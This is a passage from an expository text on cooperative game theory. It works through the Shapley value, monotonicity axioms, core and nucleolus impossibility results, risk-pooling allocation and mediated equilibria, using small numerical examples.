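In Ana's game, Ben is not in the block u(Ana, Cleo), so removing it doesn't change his payoff. The smaller game that remains is u(Ana, Ben) − u(Ana, Ben, Cleo). Cleo is only in the second block, so she gets her share of it, −1/3. All three together are worth 0 in this game, so Ana and Ben split the remaining 1/3 and get 1/6 each. Ben therefore also gets 1/6 in the original game. Cleo gets 1/6 by the same reasoning, which leaves 2/3 for Ana.

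The proof uses strong monotonicity only to show that a player's payoff depends solely on its own contributions. Young noted that this weaker condition is enough. Hart calls it surprising that this condition, together with full distribution and symmetry, implies additivity.

We can't drop any of the three conditions. Giving each player its contribution in one fixed order of arrival is fully distributing and strongly monotone but not symmetric. With the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, Ben gets 1 for the job and the other two get nothing. The Banzhaf value, which averages a player's contributions equally over all coalitions, is symmetric and strongly monotone but not fully distributing. It gives Ana 3/4 and Ben and Cleo 1/4 each, for a total of 5/4. Equal division is symmetric and fully distributing but not strongly monotone.

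Roberts' theorem loses its force when agents can have only certain valuations, and Young's theorem could similarly fail if we allowed only certain games. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a proof that helps to check this. Instead of removing blocks, it makes players interchangeable one at a time:

| Game | Players 1 and 2 | Players 1 and 3 | Players 2 and 3 | All three |
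|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Single players are worth 0 in all three games. In the third game, the players are interchangeable, so each gets 1. Player 3 has the same contributions in the second game as in the third, so player 3 also gets 1 in the second, which leaves 1.5 each for players 1 and 2. Player 2 has the same contributions in the first game as in the second, so player 2 gets 1.5 in the first.

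The theorem holds for any class of games that such a chain never leaves. Pintér shows, for example, that the class of games in which adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth meets this condition. Superadditive games with four or more players fail it, but Young's own method proves the theorem for them.

### Weaker kinds of monotonicity

Strong monotonicity implies coalitional monotonicity, which requires that if only one coalition's worth rises, none of its members gets less. This is because the rise increases each member's contribution to the rest of the coalition and leaves the member's other contributions unchanged. In *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, Basteck and Huettner (2023) recall that Martin Shubik considered coalitional monotonicity essential when a company allocates costs, to prevent "corporate idiocy". Without it, departments could lose by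 finding a cheaper way to work together.

Many solutions are coalitionally monotone. Equal division is one example, because each player's payoff depends only on v(N) and rises with it. Another solution gives each player twice its Shapley value minus an equal share of v(N). In Ana's game, she gets everything under this solution.

Equal division isn't strongly monotone. Suppose Ben and Cleo have a joint project worth 3 and Ana contributes nothing to any coalition. Equal division gives Ana 1. If the project falls through, her payoff drops to 0, although her contributions haven't changed. Coalitional monotonicity doesn't rule this out because it considers a change in one coalition's worth at a time, and here the worth of Ben and Cleo's coalition and the worth of all three players together both fall.

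A condition between these two requires that a player's payoff not fall if neither the player's marginal contributions nor v(N) falls. André Casajus and Frank Huettner proved in 2014 that, except with two players, the symmetric and fully distributing solutions that satisfy it are exactly the mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division. A mixture with equal weights gives Ana 1/2 and Ben and Cleo 1/4 each. A society that wants to reward contributions but also share general prosperity might prefer such a mixture to the Shapley value, which depends only on a player's own marginal contributions.

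Basteck and Huettner make this objection too, and they offer a different argument for the Shapley value, based on manipulation by groups. Suppose Ana and Ben earn 6 together and nothing alone, and Ana now claims that she can earn 4 of it by herself. If this doesn't affect what Cleo adds to any coalition, the Shapley value gives Ana 2 more and Ben 2 less. The two gain nothing as a pair. Basteck and Huettner prove that, except with two players, the Shapley value is the only solution that has this property for every coalition and also satisfies the following conditions:

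- It is symmetric and fully distributing, and gives nothing to players who contribute nothing.
- A coalition never gains in total when its own worth falls and all other worths stay the same.

The protection doesn't extend to claims that change an outsider's contributions. In one of their examples, the managers of a company's search and email advertising credit email alone with 12 extra sales but leave the worth of email and display together unchanged. Display then appears to add 12 fewer sales to email, so its Shapley value falls by 12/6 = 2, and the two managers together gain 2.

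### When splitting up is better

If a game isn't superadditive, the players may earn more in separate groups than all together. Béal and colleagues therefore replace full distribution with cohesive efficiency, which requires the payoffs to add up to the largest total the players can earn by dividing themselves into groups. This is much closer to efficiency in an auction. However, they prove that with three or more players, no solution is both cohesively efficient and strongly monotone.

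We can see why from a few games in which single players are worth 0.

| Game | Ana and Ben | Ana and Cleo | Ben and Cleo | All three | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| AB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AC | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BC | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AB + BC | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a solution has both properties. If we move from AB to AB + BC, Ana's contributions stay the same, and Ben's and Cleo's rise or stay the same. Nobody's payoff can fall, and since the total is 1 in both games, nobody's can rise either. The same reasoning applies to a move from BC to AB + BC, so AB and BC have the same payoffs. A similar argument shows that AC has the same payoffs too.

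Cleo gets the same payoff in AB and Z because in both games she adds nothing to Ana or Ben alone and subtracts 1 when she joins them both. Likewise, Ana gets the same payoff in BC and Z, and Ben gets the same payoff in AC and Z. Since AB, AC and BC all have the same payoffs, Z must have them too. But the payoffs add up to 1 in AB and to 0 in Z, which is a contradiction.

In an auction where each agent's value depends only on its own tastes, the efficient rule is always monotone. In a cooperative game, however, economic efficiency can rule out the strongest kind of monotonicity. With two players, paying each player the larger of its Shapley value and what it could earn alone satisfies both conditions.

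Béal and colleagues describe two versions of the Shapley value that are cohesively efficient. In one of their examples, three players own parts of a transport network. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 3, 0 and 2. Players 1 and 2 are worth 5 together, players 1 and 3 are worth 3, players 2 and 3 are worth 4, and all three are worth 6. If player 1 works alone and the other two cooperate, the three earn 7 in total, which is more than the 6 they earn when all cooperate.

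The ordinary Shapley value pays out only 6, in shares of about 2.67, 1.67 and 1.67. The first new version raises every coalition's worth to the most its members could earn by splitting up and applies Shapley's formula, which gives about 3.33, 1.33 and 2.33. The second raises only the worth of the three-player coalition, from 6 to 7, so each player gets an extra 1/3 and the payoffs are 3, 2 and 2.

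The first version is the only cohesively efficient solution that satisfies balanced contributions, a condition Myerson proposed in 1980. It requires that, for any two players, each would lose the same amount if the other left. Here, player 1 would get 3 if player 2 left, and player 2 would get 1 if player 1 left, so each would lose 1/3.

### Restoring full distribution

Solutions such as the Banzhaf value have attractive properties but don't pay out exactly v(N). We can correct the total by dividing the surplus or shortfall equally among the players, or by scaling all the payoffs by the same factor. In Ana's game, the Banzhaf payoffs of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 add up to 1/4 more than v(N). Subtracting 1/12 from each gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, while scaling gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

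Yukihiko Funaki and Yukio Koriyama justified each method in 2025, taking one underlying solution at a time. Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2026), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, look for a single procedure that can correct any solution. They assume that if the original solution always treats two players alike, the corrected one does too. They also assume that a player's corrected payoff in a given game depends only on the player's original payoff and the total of the original payoffs.

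One more condition then determines the procedure. If we require a player's corrected payoff to be the same in any two games where the player's original payoff and the surplus are the same, the procedure must divide the surplus equally. If we instead require this when the original payoff and the ratio of v(N) to the total of the original payoffs are the same, the procedure must multiply every payoff by that ratio.

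Either correction can make the Banzhaf value lose strong monotonicity. Suppose Ben and Cleo take on a separate joint project worth 1, which doesn't affect Ana's contributions. Scaling then raises Ana's payoff from 3/5 to 2/3, so her payoff falls if the project ends, even though her contributions stay the same. With three players, equal sharing always turns the Banzhaf value into the Shapley value. With four or more, it generally gives a different value, which by Young's theorem can't be strongly monotone.

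Funaki and colleagues acknowledge that v(N) may be the wrong target when a game isn't superadditive, and show how to aim for the largest possible total instead. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses cooperative games to rank pieces of training data by how much each helps a machine-learning model. It drops the requirement to distribute the full total because only the ranking matters.

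### When players can't transfer utility

If players can't pay one another, a coalition is described by the set of payoff combinations its members can achieve, rather than by a single number. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) proposed a family of egalitarian solutions for such games. Kalai's survey explains that coalitional monotonicity characterizes these solutions. Under this property, expanding what one coalition can achieve never hurts any of its members.

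Samet (1985), in *An Axiomatization of the Egalitarian Solutions*, describes the symmetric version in terms of dividends. Each coalition, starting with the smallest, gives all its members the same dividend, which may be negative, chosen so that their payoffs reach the limit of what the coalition can achieve. A player's payoff is the sum of their dividends. When players can transfer money, this produces the Shapley value. In her game, Ana gets 1/2 from the coalition with Ben, 1/2 from the coalition with Cleo and −1/3 from the coalition of all three, for a total of 2/3.

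Suppose Ana and Ben can choose among three options worth (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), where the first number is Ana's utility and the second is Ben's. They can also choose a lottery over these options, and both get 0 if they don't agree. John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950, which maximizes the product of the two gains, selects (75, 75), and so does the egalitarian solution.

Now they discover a new option worth (100, 70). Nash's solution switches to it because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, and Ben loses 5 even though the two have only gained an option. The egalitarian solution chooses the new option with probability 10/13 and (0, 100) otherwise, which gives each of them about 77.

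The egalitarian solution depends on comparing one person's utility with another's. Nash's solution doesn't, because doubling all of Ben's numbers would double every product and leave the choice the same. If we doubled Ben's numbers, the new option would be worth (100, 140). Ana can't get more than 100, so the egalitarian solution would give each of them 100. Ben's 100 would equal only 50 in the old units, although the new option would give him 70 and still give Ana 100. The outcome is therefore weakly Pareto efficient but not Pareto efficient.

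## Can a division be monotone and also stable against coalitions?

The Shapley value is monotone, but a group of players may do better by leaving. For example, if a job worth 1 requires Ana and at least one of Ben and Cleo, the Shapley value gives Ana and Ben 5/6 between them, although they could earn 1 without Cleo.

The core is the set of divisions from which no coalition could gain by leaving. A division is in the core if the payoffs add up to v(N), the worth of the coalition of all players, and the members of every coalition S together get at least v(S). In Ana's game, Ana and Ben must together get at least 1, which leaves nothing for Cleo. The same requirement for Ana and Cleo leaves nothing for Ben, so the only core division gives Ana everything.

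Some games have no core division. Suppose any two of three players can earn 1 together, and all three also earn only 1. In a core division, each pair must get at least 1. Adding these three requirements counts every player twice, so the shares must total at least 3/2, but only 1 is available.

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley showed in the 1960s that a similar calculation determines whether any given game has a core division. In this calculation, players split their time among coalitions, and a coalition that works half the time earns half its worth. The game has a core division exactly when players cannot earn more than v(N) in total by splitting their time this way. In the example, each pair can work half the time, and the pairs together earn 3/2.

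A core division distributes exactly v(N) and gives every group at least its worth, so the players can't earn more in total by splitting into separate groups. A core division is therefore economically efficient, which full distribution alone doesn't guarantee.

### The impossibility

A core rule is any rule that picks a core division whenever one exists. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, proved that no core rule is coalitionally monotone for games with five or more players. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended the result to four players. So under any core rule for four or more players, a member of some coalition can receive less when only that coalition's worth rises.

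A game from Arin (2010), in *Monotonic core solutions*, gives a short proof. We can think of players 1 and 2 as each owning a left glove and players 3 and 4 as each owning a right glove, where a matching pair sells for 12. The coalitions {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4} are then worth 12, and so is every coalition of three, which can make only one pair. All four players together are worth 24, and every other coalition is worth 0.

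Now suppose the worth of {2,3,4} rises to 24 and nothing else changes. Players 2, 3 and 4 must get at least 24, so player 1 gets 0. Players 1 and 3 must still get at least 12 together, so player 3 gets at least 12, and by the same reasoning so does player 4. This leaves nothing for player 2. Player 2 belongs to the coalition whose worth rose, so a coalitionally monotone rule can't have given player 2 more than 0 in the original game.

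We can do the same with each of the other triples, always starting from the original game:

| Triple raised to 24 | Only core division afterwards | Consequence for the original game |
|---|---|---|
| {2,3,4} | (0, 0, 12, 12) | Player 2 gets at most 0 |
| {1,3,4} | (0, 0, 12, 12) | Player 1 gets at most 0 |
| {1,2,4} | (12, 12, 0, 0) | Player 4 gets at most 0 |
| {1,2,3} | (12, 12, 0, 0) | Player 3 gets at most 0 |

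So the four players together get at most 0 in the original game, which is a contradiction because they have 24 to share. The same argument works for games with more than four players if we add players who contribute nothing, since every core division gives them 0.

The proof also works when the core doesn't shrink to a single point. Izquierdo and Rafels show this in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games* with gloves that match imperfectly, so that {1,4} and {2,3} are worth only 10 and all other worths stay the same. Raising a triple to 24 then leaves a range of core divisions, but in each of the four cases a different member of the triple gets at most 2. By monotonicity, the four players could therefore get at most 8 of the 24 in the original game.

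Izquierdo and Rafels also allow a rule to select several divisions at once. When a coalition's worth rises, the rule need only select, for each division it selected before, some division that is at least as good for every member of the coalition. No rule that selects only core divisions can meet even this requirement.

Replacing the core with the bargaining set, a looser idea of stability defined by Morton Davis and Michael Maschler, doesn't help either. Under this definition, Ana can object to Ben's share by naming a coalition that includes her but not Ben, in which every member would get more. Ben can counter with a coalition that includes him but not Ana, if it can give its members at least what they get now and match Ana's offer to anyone she tried to recruit. A division is in the bargaining set if every objection has a counter. The bargaining set contains the core, and it is nonempty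 in many games where the core is empty. Izquierdo and Rafels prove that with four or more players, no rule that always selects from the bargaining set is coalitionally monotone.

Maschler concluded that anyone who considers monotonicity essential, for example because it gives people incentives, should sometimes give up the core.

### Games that allow both

With three players, Housman and Clark found infinitely many coalitionally monotone core rules. With more players, we have to limit the games.

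In a convex game, a player's contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows. The glove game isn't convex, because player 1 adds 12 to player 3 alone but nothing to players 2 and 3 together. The three towns that save money by sharing a water plant form a convex game. Town E's contribution, for example, rises from 0 to 10 to 20 as the group it joins grows.

The Shapley value of a convex game is always in the core. Suppose the players arrive in some order and each gets its contribution to those already there. Because the game is convex, each member of a coalition S contributes at least as much as it would if only the earlier members of S were there, and those smaller contributions add up to v(S). So S gets at least v(S) in every order, and therefore also under the Shapley value, which is the average over all orders. Since the Shapley value is also coalitionally monotone, it has both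 properties on convex games.

Arin reports that several monotone core rules also exist for games with a veto player, without whom every coalition is worth 0, provided that a core division exists. The simplest, when there is one veto player, gives that player everything. No coalition could gain by leaving, because those without the veto player earn nothing and those with it can't earn more than v(N). The veto player's payoff rises with v(N), and the others always get 0. Ana's job is a game of this kind.

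A designer might prefer the most equal division in the core, but this rule is not monotone. Suppose Ana's job pays 8 if Ben, Cleo or both help her. The only core division gives Ana all 8. Now suppose the job pays 9 when both help, and still 8 when only one does. Ben and Cleo can each get at most 1, because Ana and the other helper could still earn 8 together. The most equal core division is then 7 for Ana and 1 for each helper, so Ana gets 1 less even though the total rose by 1.

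This rule therefore fails aggregate monotonicity, which requires only that nobody lose when the worth of the coalition of all players rises and no other worth changes. *Monotonicity of Social Optima With Respect to Participation Constraints* (Hougaard, Keiding and Østerdal, 2002) shows that, with three or more players, every rule that maximizes a smooth, strictly concave social welfare function over the core also fails it. In convex games, however, the rule that chooses the most equal core division is coalitionally monotone.

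### The nucleolus

In 1969, David Schmeidler proposed another way to choose a core division. The excess of a coalition is its worth minus what its members get, so a coalition with a positive excess could gain by leaving. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on, among divisions that give each player at least what it could earn alone. In a core division no excess is positive, so the nucleolus is in the core whenever the core isn't empty.

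The per capita nucleolus divides each coalition's excess by its number of members before comparing excesses across coalitions. For the three towns, the nucleolus gives E, W and S savings of 10, 5 and 5, the same as the Shapley value. The per capita nucleolus gives them about 13.3, 3.3 and 3.3.

Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1974 that the nucleolus isn't aggregate monotone. Britvin and Tarashnina give the numbers for his nine-player game in *On Monotonicity of the SM-nucleolus and the α-nucleolus*. The coalitions {1,2,3} and {7,8,9} are each worth 6, and {4,5,6} is worth 9. Player 4 or 5 paired with any one of players 1, 2 and 3 is also worth 6. All nine players together are worth 12. The nucleolus gives 2 each to players 4, 5 and 6, and 1 to everyone else, so each of these smaller coalitions has an excess of 3.

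If the total rises to 13, player 6 gets less:

1. To reduce the largest excess as much as possible, the three groups of three must share the extra 1 equally, so each group gains 1/3.
2. Players 1, 2 and 3 gain 1/9 each.
3. The pair {1,4} must also gain 1/3 to bring its excess down to the same level, so player 4 gains 2/9. Player 5 also gains 2/9.
4. Players 4, 5 and 6 gain only 3/9 as a group, so player 6 loses 1/9 and ends up with about 1.89.

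This game has no core division, since the three groups could earn a total of 21 by acting separately. But Izquierdo and Rafels cite a result by Toru Hokari that the nucleolus also fails the monotonicity test in convex games with four or more players.

The per capita nucleolus is aggregate monotone. If v(N) rises by d and each of the n players gets an extra d/n, a coalition with s members gets s·d/n more, so its excess per member falls by d/n. This drop is the same for every coalition, so the division that was best before is still best after d/n is added to each payoff.

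The per capita nucleolus can still fail to be monotone when the worth of a smaller coalition rises. In an example from Arin, any five of six players are worth 4 if they include player 1, all six are worth 10, and all other coalitions are worth 0. The per capita nucleolus gives player 1 a payoff of 5 and each of the others 1. If the worth of players 1 through 5 rises to 8 and the worth of all six rises to 12, player 1's payoff falls to 86/21, or about 4.10, even though both of these coalitions include player 1.

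We can find the cause by making the changes one at a time. Raising the total to 12 adds 1/3 to every payoff, so player 1 gets 5.33. Raising the worth of the coalition of the first five players then cuts player 1's payoff to 4.10 and raises the payoffs of players 2 to 5 from 1.33 to 1.81. This second change makes player 6 less necessary, but players 2 to 5 together gain more than player 6 loses, and the difference comes from player 1.

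This loss is avoidable within the core, because giving all 12 to player 1 is a core division of the new game. Arin proposed that a core rule should violate monotonicity only when it must do so to stay in the core. The per capita nucleolus also violates this weaker requirement, and Arin left open whether any core rule satisfies it in every game that has a core division.

Researchers also disagree about whether aggregate monotonicity is always desirable. In *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, Tauman and Zapechelnyuk (2010) construct a simple four-player economic example where they find it unappealing.

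### Does more of a resource help everyone?

A rule for dividing a physical resource is resource monotone if nobody loses when there is more to share. This is a natural requirement if the people sharing the resource can also affect how much of it there is.

The efficient rule can violate monotonicity. Suppose Alice values any amount x of a resource at x, and Bob values it at ¾x². One unit is worth 1 to Alice and 0.75 to Bob, so the efficient rule gives it to Alice. Two units are worth 2 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and splitting them would create less value than giving both to Bob. When the supply doubles, Bob gets everything and Alice's value falls from 1 to 0, so she would prefer the smaller supply.

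The egalitarian rule, which makes the two values as equal as possible, avoids this. With one unit, Alice gets 1/3 of a unit and Bob 2/3, and each values their share at 1/3. With two units, Alice gets about 0.90 and Bob 1.10, and each values their share at about 0.90. Raising everyone to a higher common value always takes more of the resource, so a larger supply allows a higher common value. With two units, the total value is only 1.81, compared with 3 under the efficient rule.

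Alice's loss comes from Bob's increasing returns. If each extra bit of the resource is worth less to a person than the one before, the efficient rule shares it so that the last bit is worth the same to everyone who gets any. When the supply grows, that common value falls, so nobody gets less than before.

Payments would also solve the problem. Bob could take both units and pay Alice 1.50, leaving both better off than when there was only one unit. Efficiency then determines who gets the resource, and a separate rule can divide the total value of 3 so that nobody loses.

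The egalitarian rule can fail to be monotone when units are indivisible. Suppose Alice values having at least one unit at 1, while Bob values one unit at 0 and two at 1. If there is one unit, Alice gets it. If there are two, the rule gives both to Alice or Bob with equal probability, so Alice's expected value falls from 1 to 1/2.

With two agents who value each indivisible good at either 0 or 1, resource monotonicity can help single out a rule. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2026) combines it with truthfulness, equal treatment of goods, and the requirement that any envy disappear if we remove one good from the envied bundle. Two further conditions ensure that any good somebody values goes to an agent who values it, which makes the allocation efficient. Every rule with all these properties maximizes the product of the two agents' values. If Ana values four goods and Ben values only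 two of them, Ben gets those two and Ana gets the other two, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

Without payments, designers who want a monotone division of several resources usually have to give up Pareto efficiency. In *Strategy-proof package assignment* (Erlanson and Szwagrzak, 2014), each agent has an ideal amount of each resource, and resource monotonicity applies to the amounts agents receive. Mechanisms must also be truthful, treat smaller groups consistently, and give everyone their ideal amounts whenever possible. The mechanisms that meet these requirements assign each agent a function with diminishing returns for each resource and maximize the sum of these functions, subject to some constraints. They are all Pareto efficient when there is one resource, but when there are several, the only Pareto-efficient one lets agents choose in a fixed order, which may leave little for those at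 the end.

### When new members join

The number of people can change as well as the amount they share. *Historical claims problems* (2025) studies how to divide something that is too small to satisfy everyone's claims. A rule is population monotone if no existing claimant gets more when new claimants arrive and the amount stays the same. Sharing in proportion to claims has this property. If two creditors claim 30 and 60 from an estate of 60, they get 20 and 40. When a third arrives with a claim of 30, the three get 15, 30 and 15.

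In a cooperative game, newcomers usually add to what the group can earn, so population monotonicity here requires that no existing member's payoff fall when a coalition grows. Yves Sprumont introduced this version in 1990. The rule must specify a division for every coalition that might form.

If the rule also shares out everything any coalition earns, all its divisions are in the core. Suppose the members of a coalition S start on their own and share what they earn, v(S). As others join, no member of S loses, so S gets at least v(S) when everyone has joined.

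Population monotonicity is harder to achieve than a core division. In the original glove game, players 1, 3 and 4 have one left glove and two right ones between them. Player 1 can make a pair with either of the others, so the core for these three gives player 1 all 12. Each of the four players holds the only left or only right glove in some group of three. Since no one's share may fall when another player joins, each would have to get at least 12 when all four cooperate, but they have only 24 to share.

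In convex games, applying the Shapley value to each coalition gives a population monotone division, because a newcomer can only enlarge the group that a member joins, and a member's contribution never falls as that group grows.

*Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (Blier-Wong and Lauzier, 2026) applies population monotonicity to groups that pool their risks, such as insurers or countries exposed to hurricanes. One such pool, the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, has expanded in stages. The paper proves that if the members are risk averse, every possible pool has a core division, but the resulting games are rarely convex.

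In one example, two coins determine the losses of three insurers, and an insurer's cost is its average loss over the worst half of the cases. Insurers 1 and 2 both lose 1 when both coins land heads, so each has a cost of 1/2. Insurer 3 loses 1 when the coins differ, so its cost is 1. Insurers 1 and 3 never lose at the same time, so a pool of the two loses 1 in three of the four cases. The pool costs 1, which is 1/2 less than their separate costs combined. The Shapley value and the nucleolus of this two-insurer pool both give insurers 1 and 3 a saving of 1/4 each.

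When insurer 2 joins, the total saving is still 1/2. Insurer 1's share falls to 1/12 under the Shapley value and to 0 under the nucleolus. This is the same as Ana's game, with insurer 3 as Ana and a job worth 1/2. The only population-monotone scheme gives insurer 3 the whole saving from the start, as if insurer 1's competitor had already joined.

A simpler rule divides the pool's cost in proportion to fixed weights. Blier-Wong and Lauzier prove that it is population monotone exactly when the cost per unit of weight never rises as the pool grows. This can fail if the newcomer's losses coincide with those of an existing member. Suppose one insurer loses 1 on heads and another loses 1 on tails. Their pool always loses 1, so with equal weights each pays 1/2. If a third insurer that loses 2 on heads then joins, the pool's cost rises to 3, and with equal weights each member pays 1. Weights based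 on expected losses would reduce this to 3/4 for the first two insurers, which is still more than the 1/2 they paid before.

The proportional rule does work if, for example, the members have interchangeable risks, evaluate them the same way, and pay equal shares. The members can also write the rule into the contract when they form the pool, without knowing who will join later.

The timing of payments can cause a different problem. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, shows that if each player in a convex game gets its full contribution on joining, players want to wait unless their contributions are the same whenever they join. In the game of the three towns, E would get 0 if it joined first and 20 if it joined last. Nobody may be willing to go first, even though the Shapley value is in the core.

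Lim solves this by giving each member an account for every coalition that might form and paying out the changes in the accounts as the coalition grows. If we use the Shapley value of each coalition, E and W each get 5 when they form a pair. When S joins, E gets another 5, S gets 5 and W gets nothing more. The payments always equal the added savings. E ends up with 10 no matter when it joins, so it has no reason to wait.

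Accounts of this kind make players indifferent about when to join, but a designer may want to reward early arrival. Two papers from 2025 study games in which players arrive one by one and each gain must be divided permanently as soon as it appears. In *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games*, the players either complete a job worth 1 or earn nothing. If payoffs must match the Shapley value on average over all orders of arrival, and nobody's share may ever fall, only players who are critical when the job is completed can get a share. A player is critical if the others present couldn't do the job without them. If Ben arrives first, then Ana, then Cleo, the job is complete when Ana arrives. Ben and Ana are both critical at that point, and Cleo gets nothing.

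Giving everything to the first critical player rewards Ben for coming early but leaves Ana with nothing, although the job can't be done without her. *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (2025) points out that later players may then have no incentive to join. The paper also studies a condition that gives early players a reason to stay by requiring that every earlier player who is critical get part of any gain a new arrival brings.

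## What can a mediator do for efficiency in a game it does not control?

A third party that wants an efficient outcome often cannot write the rules and has to work with a game that already exists, such as drivers picking routes or firms setting prices. It may only give advice, or it may play for anyone who authorizes it, or it may also promise payments. A designer who could watch every action and impose any fine could bring about any outcome. Few real authorities have that power, so Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz study weaker authorities in *Group Dominant Strategies*.

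Suppose Ana and Ben meet at a narrow bridge, and each can yield or push ahead. The first number is Ana's payoff.

| | Ben yields | Ben pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ana pushes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The players' total payoff is highest, at 12, when both yield, but either could gain 1 by pushing while the other yields. If a third party can only announce a plan to both players, they will follow it only if it is a Nash equilibrium. In the best equilibrium, each player yields with probability 2/3, and the total payoff averages 9⅓.

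### Advice

An adviser who speaks to each player privately can do better. Suppose the adviser tells both to yield half the time, only Ana to push a quarter of the time, and only Ben to push the remaining quarter. If Ana hears "yield", the chance that Ben is yielding is 2/3. She expects 4⅔ whether she yields or pushes, so she has no reason to ignore the advice. If she hears "push", she knows Ben is yielding, so pushing gives her 7 instead of 6. This is a correlated equilibrium, and the players' total payoff averages 10.5. No adviser can achieve more, because telling both to yield more often would give a player who hears "yield" a reason to push.

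Players may be willing to follow advice that gives them a lower total payoff than any Nash equilibrium. If the adviser tells both to push a fifth of the time and only one to push the rest of the time, neither can gain by disobeying. Their payoffs then total 7.2 on average, compared with at least 9 in every Nash equilibrium of this game.

*The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) finds the best correlated equilibrium of a game in which people decide whether to go to a bar that is unpleasant when it is too empty or too full. In some versions of the game, a mediator's best advice cuts the total cost by an arbitrarily large factor compared with the best Nash equilibrium. In some versions, the total cost under the best advice is still arbitrarily many times the lowest possible.

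When players have private information, they can report it to the adviser before getting advice. If each player does best by reporting honestly and following the advice when the others do the same, the result is a communication equilibrium. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019) explain in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* that no richer system of messages can achieve more in a game with one round of moves. In games with several rounds, the adviser may also need to promise a player in advance that it will ignore their report.

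Sometimes the players could do as well without a mediator, by talking to each other. Suppose Ana knows the condition of a used car and Ben decides whether to buy it. Ben has only two actions, so all that matters to Ana is the chance that he buys. Let h be that chance when she wants him to buy, and l the chance when she doesn't. Ana will report the condition truthfully only if h and l are each the same in all the conditions they cover, and h is at least as high as l.

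If h equals l, the advice tells Ben nothing. If h is larger, let G be Ben's expected gain from buying in the conditions where Ana wants him to buy, and G′ his expected gain in the others, each weighted by how likely those conditions are. Ben obeys both kinds of advice only if

hG + lG′ ≥ 0 and (1 − h)G + (1 − l)G′ ≤ 0.

Multiplying the first inequality by 1 − l and the second by l, then subtracting, gives (h − l)G ≥ 0, so G isn't negative. By similar steps, G′ isn't positive. Ben would therefore be willing to do whatever Ana openly asked. She would always get the action she wants, and his expected gain would be G, which is at least hG + lG′. So a mediator can't improve any measure of welfare that is monotone in both players' utilities, meaning that it never falls when either player becomes better off.

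An adviser can help when there are three actions. Suppose Ana's project is equally likely to be strong or weak, and Ben decides how much money to give it.

| | Full funding | Part funding | No funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong project | 2, 4 | 0, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Weak project | 1, 0 | 2, 3 | 0, 4 |

If Ben knows nothing about the project, he gives part funding. Ana can't credibly tell him its quality, because he would give a weak project nothing, so she would call a weak project strong. A mediator can pass on only some of her information. If she reports a strong project, it recommends full funding half the time and part funding otherwise. If she reports a weak one, it always recommends part funding. Ben follows both recommendations, and Ana has no reason to lie. Her expected payoff with a strong project rises from 0 to 1, and Ben's average payoff rises from 3 to 3.25.

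### Playing for those who authorize it

Advice doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. In the version Tennenholtz uses in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so nobody would follow advice to cooperate.

Now suppose a reliable mediator offers to play for anyone who authorizes it. It announces that it will cooperate for both players if both authorize it, and defect for that player if only one does.

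| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects | Ben authorizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Ana defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Ana authorizes | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Authorizing the mediator is never worse for Ana than her other two choices, and if Ben authorizes it too, she gets 4 instead of 1 or 0. Both players can therefore authorize it and get the efficient outcome. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player gains nothing by being the only one to authorize the mediator.

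In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues define a mediator as a list of lotteries, one for each group T of players, over the joint actions that T could take. Each player either chooses an action or authorizes the mediator, and if exactly the players in T authorize it, the mediator draws their actions from the lottery for T. The list is a mediated equilibrium if no player gains by refusing when everyone else authorizes the mediator.

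A player who refuses the mediator faces whatever it plays for the others. The mediator can therefore support an outcome exactly when each player gets at least as much as they could get if the others used a joint lottery to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. At the bridge, the mediator can yield for both players and threaten that if one refuses, it will push for the other. A player who refuses then gets at most 2 instead of 6, so the mediator achieves the full total of 12. More generally, it can support any outcome that everyone prefers to some Nash equilibrium, by threatening to play that equilibrium. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that this also holds for repeated play, reputation systems and contracts with payments.

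This differs from a cooperative game in two ways. As a cooperative game, the prisoner's dilemma would give the pair a worth of 8 and each player alone a worth of 1, and a split of 7 and 1 would be in the core. A mediator who can't move money can't offer that split, because the only way to earn 8 is for both players to get 4. A mediator's agreements also bind only those who sign them. A player who stays out gets a payoff from the actual game instead of an assumed worth, and that payoff depends on what the mediator plays for the others.

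### Groups that refuse together

A mediated equilibrium ensures only that no player gains by refusing the mediator alone. In 2006, Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced strong mediated equilibrium, in which no group can make all its members better off by refusing together. The prisoner's dilemma mediator meets this condition, because the two players can't both get more than 4.

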